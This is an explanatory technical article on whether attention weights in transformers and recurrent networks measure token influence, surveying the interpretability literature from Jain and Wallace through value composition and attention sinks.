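# Transformer architectures that make attention weights readable as token-to-token influence

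## What an attention weight measures and what counts as influence

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence, by repeatedly moving information between positions in the sequence. It does this through attention, which computes a set of non-negative attention weights for each position. These weights sum to one and determine how much the position takes from each position it can draw on. Most current language models and many image models are transformers.

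In an ordinary transformer, attention weights are not reliable as shares of influence, although they look like percentages and each seems to belong to a particular word. A small family of modified transformers restricts the network so that the weights can be read this way exactly, or nearly so, for part of the computation. Judging those designs requires knowing what an attention weight multiplies and what "influence" means, since the word has at least three senses that can give different results in practice.

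### Tokens, embeddings and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (In an image model, a token is usually a square patch.) For each token in its vocabulary, the model has a learned vector, called an embedding, that represents the token without any context. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, uses 768 numbers per embedding, and accepts at most 1,024 tokens in one input (Taylor, 2024, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*). It also adds to each embedding a vector that encodes the token's position in the input.

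That sum is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so the stream is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing and the layers have no other way to pass on results. A layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network, which is non-linear and works on one position at a time. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

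Taylor points out that this layout makes the attention weights the only part of the network that acts across positions. If the third word of a sentence affects the prediction made after the tenth, the effect went through attention somewhere. That part of the case for reading the weights is sound, but it doesn't identify which weights carried the effect. Each attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and compute separate weights. Taylor's GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, so every position has 144 sets of attention weights.

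### One head as a weighted sum

Write $x_j$ for the vector that a head reads from the residual stream at position $j$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_j = x_j W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

Queries and keys set the weights. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ gives a score for that pair. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, divides the score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and then applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total:

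$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_n \exp(q_i \cdot k_n / \sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The paper writes attention for all positions at once as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d_k})\,V$. In a model that generates text from left to right, position $i$ can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

The head then adds up the values in these proportions and multiplies the sum by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings the result back to the width of the residual stream. Matrix multiplication is linear, so it makes no difference whether $W_O$ acts on the sum or on each value separately. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use that fact to rewrite the head's output at position $i$ as a sum over sources. Leaving out constant bias terms, it is

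$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, u_j, \qquad u_j = x_j W_V W_O.$$

The vector $u_j$ is the value after the output projection, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is only its coefficient in the sum. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions to take from is separate from the choice of what to take. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ govern the positions, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ govern the content. The heads in a layer add their outputs into the stream, so the attention layer's output is the same sum taken over heads as well as sources.

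### A small weight on a large vector

Suppose a head at position $i$ attends to two sources, A and B, and the residual stream has two dimensions. A gets four times the weight of B, but B has the longer vector.

| Source | Weight | Projected value | Weight × value | Length of product | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | (0.5, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 24% |
| B | 0.2 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 76% |

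The head's output is (1.0, 0.8), and most of it comes from B. The shares in the last column follow a measure that Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose. It projects each source's term onto the total output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij} u_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|u_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, u_j).$$

So a contribution is the product of a weight, a relative size and a direction. The shares sum to one, but unlike attention weights they can be negative. If we reverse A's vector to (−0.5, 0), the output becomes (0.2, 0.8). A's share is then −12% and B's is 112%, so A's contribution opposes the output even though A receives 80% of the attention.

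Trained models do behave like this, and for some tokens it is normal. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in missing words. BERT's heads put very large weights on the separator token, a marker that ends each passage and has no meaning of its own, but the vectors at those markers were small. Across heads, the weight and the vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, so the weights were not systematically misleading, although the vector lengths still typically varied by about 22% around their mean.

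Cunningham and Muça Cirone found a wider gap in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. The first token of an input received 71% of the attention on average but supplied 14% of the contribution. Over all tokens, attention weight alone explained 5.5% of the variance in contribution. Leaving out the first token raised that to 45%, and multiplying the weight by the direction term raised it to 83%, compared with 58% for the size term. Their measure of contribution is only one possible yardstick, since a later layer may read from a direction in which the total output is small. Still, zeroing the value vectors of the tokens ranked highest by this measure worsened predictions in four language models more than zeroing those of the tokens with the highest attention weights. These main tests did not zero the heavily attended first token or others like it.

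### When a weight would be an influence

The sum over sources shows what has to be true before $\alpha_{ij}$ can stand for the influence of token $j$.

For an attention weight to measure the influence of token $j$, the value it multiplies has to come from that token alone. This is true in the first layer, where $x_j$ is the token's embedding plus its position. After one round of attention, $x_j$ also contains information from other positions, so weights in later layers apply to a position rather than to a single token.

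A reader has to know the size and direction of $u_j$. As Cunningham and Muça Cirone explain, anyone who reads the weights alone assumes that all the projected values have about the same length and point in the same direction as the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between value and output averaged 0.012, which is close to no alignment. The vectors need not be equal, provided that the reader has them and can do the multiplication.

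Any later operation must also keep the sources' contributions separate. Multiplying by a further matrix $M$ does this, because $(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}u_j)M$ is still a sum with one term per source. A non-linear function generally does not. For example, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If one source contributes 2 and another −3, ReLU returns zero for their sum, but 2 and 0 for the two inputs taken separately. There is no obvious way to divide the zero between the sources. Feed-forward networks contain many such functions. Normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers apply before each layer, causes a milder version of the problem because it divides by a quantity that depends on every term in the stream.

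One kind of model, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in full, comes close to meeting every requirement. It has a single attention layer and no feed-forward network, and a model this small is a weak language model. Their analysis also leaves out normalisation. Each logit is then a direct term from the current token plus a sum, over heads and sources, of the attention weight times a number that depends only on the source token and the token being predicted. These numbers could be stored in a table, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000, each head would need about 2.5 billion entries.

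### Three senses of influence

Even there, "influence" covers only part of what a token does. A prompt in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model, receives "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally".

*Content influence* is what a source token contributes through the value vector that attention moves and adds. Here the vector moved from "Sally" to the end of the prompt raises the logit for "Sally". Elhage and colleagues describe how to isolate content influence by running the model once to record all the attention weights, then again with those weights held fixed. In a model with only attention layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and whatever a token still contributes is content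 influence.

*Weight-setting influence* is the influence a token has by changing queries or keys, and therefore how much attention other tokens get. The first "Aunt" has this influence because earlier heads copy information from it to the position of "Sally", where that information becomes part of the key and marks the position as holding an aunt's name. Kamath and colleagues tested this by scaling down the "name of an aunt or uncle" component at "Sally". They did so only in the score computation of selected heads, and left the values those heads moved unchanged. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names instead. If we held the weights fixed, we would learn only that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally", which Kamath and colleagues rightly say is not a useful explanation.

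A token's *total influence* is how much the output changes, by any route through the model, when the token is replaced with another. If "Mrs" replaces the first "Aunt", the total influence of that swap is the change in the probability of "Sally". *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses a similar definition that removes the token without replacing it and measures the drop in the log-probability of the text the model had produced.

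For a single head the connection between the senses is exact. If a change in the input turns the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ into $\alpha'_{ij}$ and the projected values $u_j$ into $u'_j$, then

$$o'_i - o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}(u'_j - u_j) + \sum_j (\alpha'_{ij} - \alpha_{ij})\,u'_j.$$

The left-hand sum is the change in content at the old weights, and the right-hand sum is the effect of the shift in weights. When both change at once, which sum includes the overlap is a matter of convention. In the table's example, a new token could replace source A, with the same projected value but a key that matches the query less well, so that both weights become 0.5. The content sum would be zero, but the output would move from (1.0, 0.8) to (1.75, 2.0) because source B gets more weight. Removing A would leave B with a weight of 1 and an output of (3, 4), a change more than nine times as long as A's original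 contribution, which had a length of 0.4.

Softmax is responsible for this, since it makes the sources compete for a fixed total. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that goes into the softmax. Differentiating the sum over sources gives

$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\,(u_j - o_i),$$

so raising one source's score pulls the output towards that source's vector and away from everyone else's. A source with a zero vector has no content influence, but by holding a large weight it keeps all the others small. The heavily attended first token in Llama-3.1-8B seems to do something of this kind, and its short vector matters as well. Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank that vector towards zero and the model's prediction error rose steadily, which would be odd if the token were only a place to park unused attention.

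Weight-setting influence is the hardest of the three to determine. The weights show which positions won the competition for attention, but not why, and Kamath and colleagues note that explaining why one position won may require explaining why the others lost. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the field still lacks tools to explain why a model attends to a particular token. They propose a method that splits the query-key space into interpretable components.

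### Why anyone wants the reading

Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that others have already tried to identify which inputs a decision rested on in order to attach citations to generated statements, find biases, and check whether a model's explanation of itself matches what it did. The direct way to identify these inputs is to remove parts of the input and run the model again. This took at least 32 extra runs to match the quality of their own method, and the process must be repeated for every new answer.

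A transformer computes attention weights for every prediction, so using them takes almost no extra computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) relies on this to trace generated text back to regions of an image. In a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it collects 1,152 averaged weights for each pair of text span and image region, with negligible overhead. Some fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never store the full table of weights, so software has to recompute the relevant ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recomputed them and produced their attributions in less than half the time of a single run of Llama-3.1-8B.

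It is less settled how well attention weights predict the effects of removing parts of the input. The usual shortcut is to average the weights over all heads. Earlier work had found this average adequate for some models and badly wrong for others, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it predicted the effects of removal quite poorly for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. They instead learned one coefficient per head, using 2,000 training examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. With those coefficients, the weights did about as well as running many removals for each new example. The weights of an ordinary transformer therefore do carry information about total influence, but it took a large number of removal experiments to learn how much each head should count.

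## The first dispute, over attention in recurrent networks

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction began in 2019, with recurrent networks much simpler than a transformer. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time, using each word's embedding to update a vector called the hidden state. Most of the studies used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each update. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text once from each end and joins the two states at each word, so the hidden state $h_t$ at word $t$ can hold information from the whole text.

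A single attention layer sits on top and passes a weighted sum of the hidden states to a classifier. For a yes-or-no task, leaving out constants,

$$c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t, \qquad \hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c),$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. There are no heads to average over and no later layers, and each word has exactly one weight. If attention weights work as shares of influence in any practical model, they ought to work here.

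### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used ten English datasets to test whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Seven were for two-way classification, such as telling positive from negative film reviews (IMDB and single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST) or finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries. The others involved answering questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if the weights explained predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the predictions.

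They used two such measures. The gradient gives the change in the output when a word's input changes slightly and the attention weights stay fixed, so it measures content influence. Leave-one-out measures total influence by deleting the word. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

The agreement was weak. On IMDB reviews, τ between attention and the gradient averaged 0.37, and τ between attention and leave-one-out averaged about 0.30. On 20 Newsgroups, where the task is to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, no average was above 0.14. The highest average on any dataset was 0.47. The gradient and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other than with attention.

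Jain and Wallace suspected the encoder, the part of the network that turns embeddings into hidden states. They trained a simpler model in which $h_t$ comes from word $t$ alone, and its weights had a τ of about 0.65 with the gradient on both IMDB and 20 Newsgroups. The chain rule explains the difference. Let $z = \theta \cdot c$ be the score before it becomes a probability, and $e_t$ the embedding of word $t$. With the weights held fixed,

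$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\, \theta^{\top} \frac{\partial h_s}{\partial e_t}.$$

In the simpler model, every term except $s = t$ is zero, so $\alpha_t$ scales the whole effect of word $t$. In a bidirectional LSTM, the word affects every hidden state, so its effect depends on all the weights. A word with a tiny weight can have a large effect if heavily weighted states contain information about it.

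Jain and Wallace acknowledged that noise could lower the correlation, because Kendall's τ counts the order of many irrelevant words. But the same noise should have affected the simpler model, whose correlation was much higher.

### Different weights, the same prediction

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights affected a trained network's output by holding its hidden states fixed and shuffling the weights among the words 100 times per text. In many texts, the median change in the prediction was close to zero, even when one word had originally held a large share of the weight.

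Jain and Wallace also used an optimiser to search for adversarial weights, which for each text meant weights as far as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the distance between the two sets of weights with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the sets put no weight on the same words. The search often got close to that maximum.

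One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a negative film review. The original attention weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set. Heatmaps of the two sets would suggest that different words were responsible for the same prediction, and Jain and Wallace argue that they cannot both be right.

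The discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, because moving attention weight away from a few words in them changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace think those words are almost enough to establish the diagnosis.

### Zeroing the highest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of how the encoder has already transformed the words. Their models sorted Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics and predicted ratings for IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews.

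Their test sets a weight to zero, rescales the others to sum to one again, and checks whether the predicted class changes. A little algebra gives the effect of removing vector $k$ on the weighted sum:

$$c' - c = \frac{\alpha_k}{1-\alpha_k}\,(c - h_k).$$

Removing even a heavily weighted vector therefore changes nothing if it equals the weighted average.

Serrano and Smith tested recurrent models that attend over sentences by comparing the effect of removing the sentence with the highest weight and removing a random one. Neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. In about 8% to 12%, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. The decision probably survived partly because documents are redundant. For example, several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic. Removing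 the top sentence usually had the larger effect on the output probabilities, but the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights were 0.4 apart.

Serrano and Smith then removed vectors in order of attention weight until the decision changed. Ordering them by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight usually changed the decision with fewer removals. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention order did. In recurrent models that attended over all the words at once, removing most of the text's vectors often left the decision unchanged.

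Changing the encoder made a large difference here too. Decisions flipped much sooner when Serrano and Smith replaced the recurrent network with an encoder that let each vector draw on only two words to either side. They flipped even sooner with no encoder, and attention then ranked the vectors about as well as gradients did, or better. But these models were less accurate. Among models that attended over words, removing the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 3.2 percentage points on Yahoo Answers and 6.4 on Amazon.

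### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the adversarial ones. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them, then run a separate search for each text. An IMDB review averages 179 words, so the search could typically adjust about 179 weights to reproduce one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter found its success unsurprising and argued that it did not show that any trained model would distribute its attention that way.

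They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training models that gave every hidden state the same weight. The F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They dropped both datasets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens part of Jain and Wallace's original case, because 20 Newsgroups had produced some of their lowest correlations.

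Wiegreffe and Pinter also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights were stable on SST but varied widely on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those summaries less impressive.

For a fairer adversary, they trained a whole second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending differently. For each text its loss was

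$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $b$ is the original model and $a$ the adversary. TVD measures the distance between their predictions, KL the distance between their weights, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. On all four remaining datasets they found adversaries that classified as well as the original and whose weights had an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4. The IMDB adversary's predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 on average. So trained models with very different weights and nearly the same predictions do exist. On most datasets, though, they could not diverge as cheaply as the separate searches had suggested.

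In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter moved the weights into another model, a small classifier that processes each word without its context. They trained this classifier and forced it to combine the words using those weights. The table gives F1 scores for the LSTM and for the classifier.

| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, equal weights | Classifier, equal weights | Classifier, own weights | Classifier, LSTM's weights | Classifier, adversary's weights |
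|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The classifier did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, while the adversary's weights were a poor guide on every dataset except Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary training gives the weights some meaning. That seems right, but the result shows only that the weights pick out words that help predict the label. It does not establish that the LSTM's own prediction depended on those words in proportion to their weights.

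### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Much of the disagreement was about what counts as an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its decision, and it can be plausible without being faithful. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) distinguishes between the words people rely on, the words the model relies on, and the attention weights, and notes that only the weights are directly visible. A heatmap that highlights "waste" in a bad review would satisfy most readers even if the model had based its prediction on other words.

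Jain and Wallace wanted faithful explanations, and took the existence of an alternative set of weights as evidence against the original set. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers one explanation, and that finding another does not make it false. If the aim is plausibility, an explanation need not be unique, and the way to test it is to ask people about it, which Jain and Wallace had not done.

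On faithfulness, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that when a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, studying its attention does not reveal how it turns inputs into outputs. They say their own adversarial models should worry anyone who hopes to find a single true interpretation in the weights. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that a prediction may have several good explanations and that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights.

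In any given run, the classifier receives the products $\alpha_t h_t$, even if other weights would have given a similar sum. But the existence of such weights undermines the claim that the network predicted "negative" *because* it attended to "waste", since it would have made the same prediction while attending to something else.

The dispute was never clearly resolved. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the main papers were all concerned with faithful explanation, and recommends using methods already designed to score input words for that purpose rather than attention. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes a later study in which attention weights matched other importance measures and human judgement on tasks with two input texts, but were not faithful on tasks with one. Jain and Wallace had found modest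 correlations on sentence pairs, so even that division is uncertain. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still described the debate as unlikely to end soon.

### Hidden states that are nearly alike

By 2020 some researchers had begun to change the network instead of arguing over how to read it. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, traced the problem to the similarity of the hidden states. Attention weights sum to one, so if every $h_t$ were the same vector, the weighted sum would equal that vector under any weights. Shuffling the weights would not change the sum, and neither would removing the largest one, because $c - h_k$ in the removal formula would be zero.

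They measured similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all $T$ states, $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar{h}).$$

A value of 1 means all the states point the same way. Ordinary LSTMs scored between 0.43 and 0.77 across the datasets, and vectors in random directions scored between 0.02 and 0.30.

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways to spread the states out. Their Orthogonal LSTM computes a provisional state $\hat{h}_t$ and then subtracts the part of it that lies along the sum of the earlier states:

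$$h_t = \hat{h}_t - \frac{\hat{h}_t \cdot m_t}{m_t \cdot m_t}\, m_t, \qquad m_t = \sum_{i<t} h_i.$$

The Diversity LSTM keeps the network unchanged but trains it with an added loss penalty proportional to conicity. The penalty cut conicity by 71% to 93%. Accuracy usually changed little (on IMDB it fell from 89.5% to 88.5%), but on questions about CNN news articles it fell from 63.1% to 58.2% with the Diversity LSTM and to 54.3% with the Orthogonal LSTM.

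The explanation tests mostly improved. Shuffling the weights of either modified network now changed the output substantially, and removing the most heavily weighted states generally flipped decisions sooner. In the Diversity LSTM the correlation between weights and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, though it fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on sentence pairs. (These are Pearson correlations, which Mohankumar and colleagues preferred because the many low-ranked words distort Kendall's τ.)

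They tested plausibility separately. The ordinary LSTM put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens. The Diversity LSTM reduced that share to 3.1%. Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two models on four datasets and preferred the Diversity LSTM's in 62% to 99% of cases.

Spreading the states apart makes the weights matter, but neither method requires $h_t$ to represent word $t$. Each state could point in its own direction and still summarise a different stretch of the text. The shift of attention away from punctuation is only indirect evidence that this happened less than before.

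### Tying each hidden state to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, worked on that link directly. A network that only has to classify a text has no reason to preserve the identity of each word, and they suspected that this was why the weights were hard to interpret. They tried several remedies on two-way classification tasks:

- *Concat* appends the word's embedding to its hidden state, and a close variant, *residual*, adds the embedding to the state.
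- *Tying* penalises the distance between the state and the embedding, by adding $\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_t \|h_t - e_t\|^2$ to the loss, where $\delta$ sets the strength.
- *Masked words* hides 15% of the words in an extra training task and makes the network identify each one from the hidden state at its position.

They then replaced the trained weights with equal or shuffled ones. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, and the points lost, for models with additive attention, which Jain and Wallace also used.

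| Model | IMDB F1 | Loss, equal weights | Loss, shuffled | SST F1 | Loss, equal weights | Loss, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 88.3 | 10.0 | 13.4 | 84.2 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Concat | 88.3 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 83.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Tying | 87.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 | 83.5 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| Masked words | 87.5 | 22.8 | 26.5 | 82.8 | 5.9 | 15.6 |

Tying made the predictions depend much more on the attention weights but lowered F1 by about one point. The masked-word task helped less reliably. With dot-product attention, it left the IMDB model slightly less sensitive to its attention weights than the ordinary LSTM was.

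Little changed with the concat model. Tutek and Šnajder estimated how much information the hidden states share with the embeddings, and on common IMDB words the residual model scored 5.0, close to tying (5.2) and about twice the ordinary LSTM's score (2.5). They report that the residual and concat models performed alike when the weights were altered. So storing the word in the vector was not enough to make its weight matter, probably because the classifier could still use the context stored in the same vector.

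They also looked at what each hidden state would predict by itself. Because the classifier is linear, its score splits into one score per position:

$$\theta \cdot c = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t).$$

If a three-word text has scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, any attention weights give a probability between 0.948 and 0.957. If the scores are 6, 0 and 0, weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give 0.953, but moving all the weight off the first word lowers the probability to 0.5. Ordinary LSTMs often produced nearly equal scores, as in the first example. On AG News, where the model sorts business from world news, a single position gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, and tying reduced this to 0.62.

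When the scores are nearly equal, each vector encodes nearly the same prediction for the whole text. The weights are still the true coefficients of the sum, but they cannot show which words matter because the vectors no longer represent single words.

Tutek and Šnajder caution that their repair has limits. If a prediction changes with the weights, the weights matter, but this doesn't show that the most heavily weighted word is the most important one. Most of their datasets had no human annotations of the relevant words to check this against. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to keep attention away from chosen words without losing accuracy.

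Easy tasks may also partly explain why tying reduces accuracy so little. Mohankumar and colleagues included a model that processes each word without context, and on SST it reached 80.1%, about the same as their two modified LSTMs. On the simplest bAbI task, which asks questions such as "Where is Sandra?" after a few sentences about who went where, it scored 42%, while the Diversity LSTM got everything right. Keeping a vector close to its own word does little harm when single words settle the answer, but the bAbI questions require the network to connect a name with a place.

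Depth made the problem worse in some preliminary tests by Tutek and Šnajder. Switching to equal weights lowered the ordinary IMDB model's score by 10.0 points with one LSTM layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. The tied model lost 56.2, 51.2 and 7.6 points. The masked-word model was an exception, losing 87.1 points at three layers, and Tutek and Šnajder advise caution about all of these results. But the ordinary models became less sensitive to their attention weights with depth on all four datasets tested. Transformers are usually much deeper, and their attention mixes the positions again in every layer.

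## Ordinary transformers, where layers mix the tokens

A small example shows how far the mixing in a transformer's earlier layers can mislead someone who reads the weights of a later one.

Take three tokens, A, B and C, and suppose that content mixes in plain proportions, with no matrices changing its size or direction. After layer 1, position B holds 0.9 of token A and 0.1 of token B, while positions A and C hold only their own tokens. In layer 2, position C gives a weight of 0.8 to position B, 0.1 to position A and 0.1 to itself. The share of its new content that comes from token A is

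$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.82.$$

Token B supplies 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and token C supplies the remaining 0.1. A map of the layer-2 weights would give B 0.8, ten times its actual share. That weight is correct for position B, but it is a mistake to read it as the influence of the token that started there.

### Values that carry context

The cause is what Elhage and colleagues call value composition: the output of one head becomes part of the value that a later head moves. Consider two attention layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. Let $e_k$ be the embedding of token $k$, and let $M^{(1)}$ and $M^{(2)}$ be the two heads' products $W_V W_O$. The second head's output at position $i$ is then

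$$o_i^{(2)} = \sum_j \alpha^{(2)}_{ij}\, e_j M^{(2)} + \sum_k \Big(\sum_j \alpha^{(2)}_{ij}\,\alpha^{(1)}_{jk}\Big)\, e_k M^{(1)} M^{(2)}.$$

The left-hand sum is content that the second head takes directly from the embeddings, and its coefficients are the weights on the map. The right-hand sum is content that the first head already moved. Its coefficient for token $k$ sums over every route through an intermediate position, and the content passes through both heads' matrices. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own pattern and matrix, though no attention map displays that pattern.

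Virtual heads far outnumber real ones. GPT-2's 144 heads form 9,504 pairs in which one head is in a later layer than the other. Counting chains of any length gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes, because at each of the 12 layers content can go through one of 12 heads or skip the layer.

Most of those routes may carry very little influence. Elhage and colleagues tested this in a two-layer model with only attention layers. They froze the attention weights, as in their method for isolating content influence, and saved each head's output instead of adding it to the residual stream. Each head could therefore draw only on the embeddings. In the next run, they added the saved outputs to the stream, so that every head contributed without building on another. Comparing the losses isolates the effect of the chains, which was small. They suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models, which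 have more layers to chain together.

Heads also build on one another through queries and keys, and the same small models gave a clear example. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. An induction head at the second "Harry" attends to "Potter" and raises the score of "Potter" as the next word. It can do this because, as in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, an earlier head has copied information from the first "Harry" into the key at "Potter". The induction head's weights correctly identify "Potter" as the word being copied, but the first "Harry" may get almost no weight even though it helped set those weights.

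### How much of a token stays at its position

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT, using 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. They first tested whether the vector at a position still identifies its token. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the vectors back to the input embeddings, then checked whether the nearest embedding in the same example belonged to the correct token. This recovered 93% of the tokens even in the last of BERT's 12 layers.

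They then estimated how much of each vector was due to its own token. With $h_j^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $j$ after layer $l$, the share of token $i$ is

$$\frac{\|\partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial e_i\|}{\sum_k \|\partial h_j^{(l)} / \partial e_k\|},$$

the sensitivity of the vector to that token's embedding, relative to its sensitivity to all the tokens.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
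|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The examples averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token 1.7%. The share for the position's own token is still well above that at the end, but nearly 90% of the sensitivity is to other tokens.

The two results are compatible because a vector can contain enough of its token to identify it and still consist mostly of context. Similarly, appending a word's embedding to an LSTM's hidden state preserved the word without making its attention weight matter. Labeling the rows and columns of a deep layer's attention map with words relies on the 93% figure, but reading the entries as influence would require the own-token share to be close to 100%.

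Brunner and colleagues' shares differ somewhat from the content shares in the opening example. The gradient also registers small changes in the attention weights, and taking lengths means that contributions that would cancel each other both count in full. Still, the direction of the result is hard to dispute. They also found that most of the context in a vector comes from nearby words, at every depth. So an attention weight often points to roughly the right part of the sentence, even when it points to the wrong word.

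### Large weights that move little

Besides depth, attention sinks are another source of error. Trained transformers often develop these sinks, which are tokens that receive a large weight but contribute little content. Two examples from the first section are the first token in Llama-3.1-8B and the separator token in BERT.

A head's softmax weights must sum to one even when no position holds anything useful, so when the head should do nothing, its weight must go somewhere harmless. Elhage and colleagues saw this in their induction heads, which attend to the first token when the current word has not occurred before. Kobayashi and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing the weight on BERT's separators did not affect its predictions. The vectors at those positions are short, which explains the result.

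The same effect occurs with common words, but it is weaker. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked the words in BERT's vocabulary by frequency and compared the ranks with the average length of the projected value and with the average attention weight. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while the weights showed almost no relation to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly through the values, which the attention weights alone don't show.

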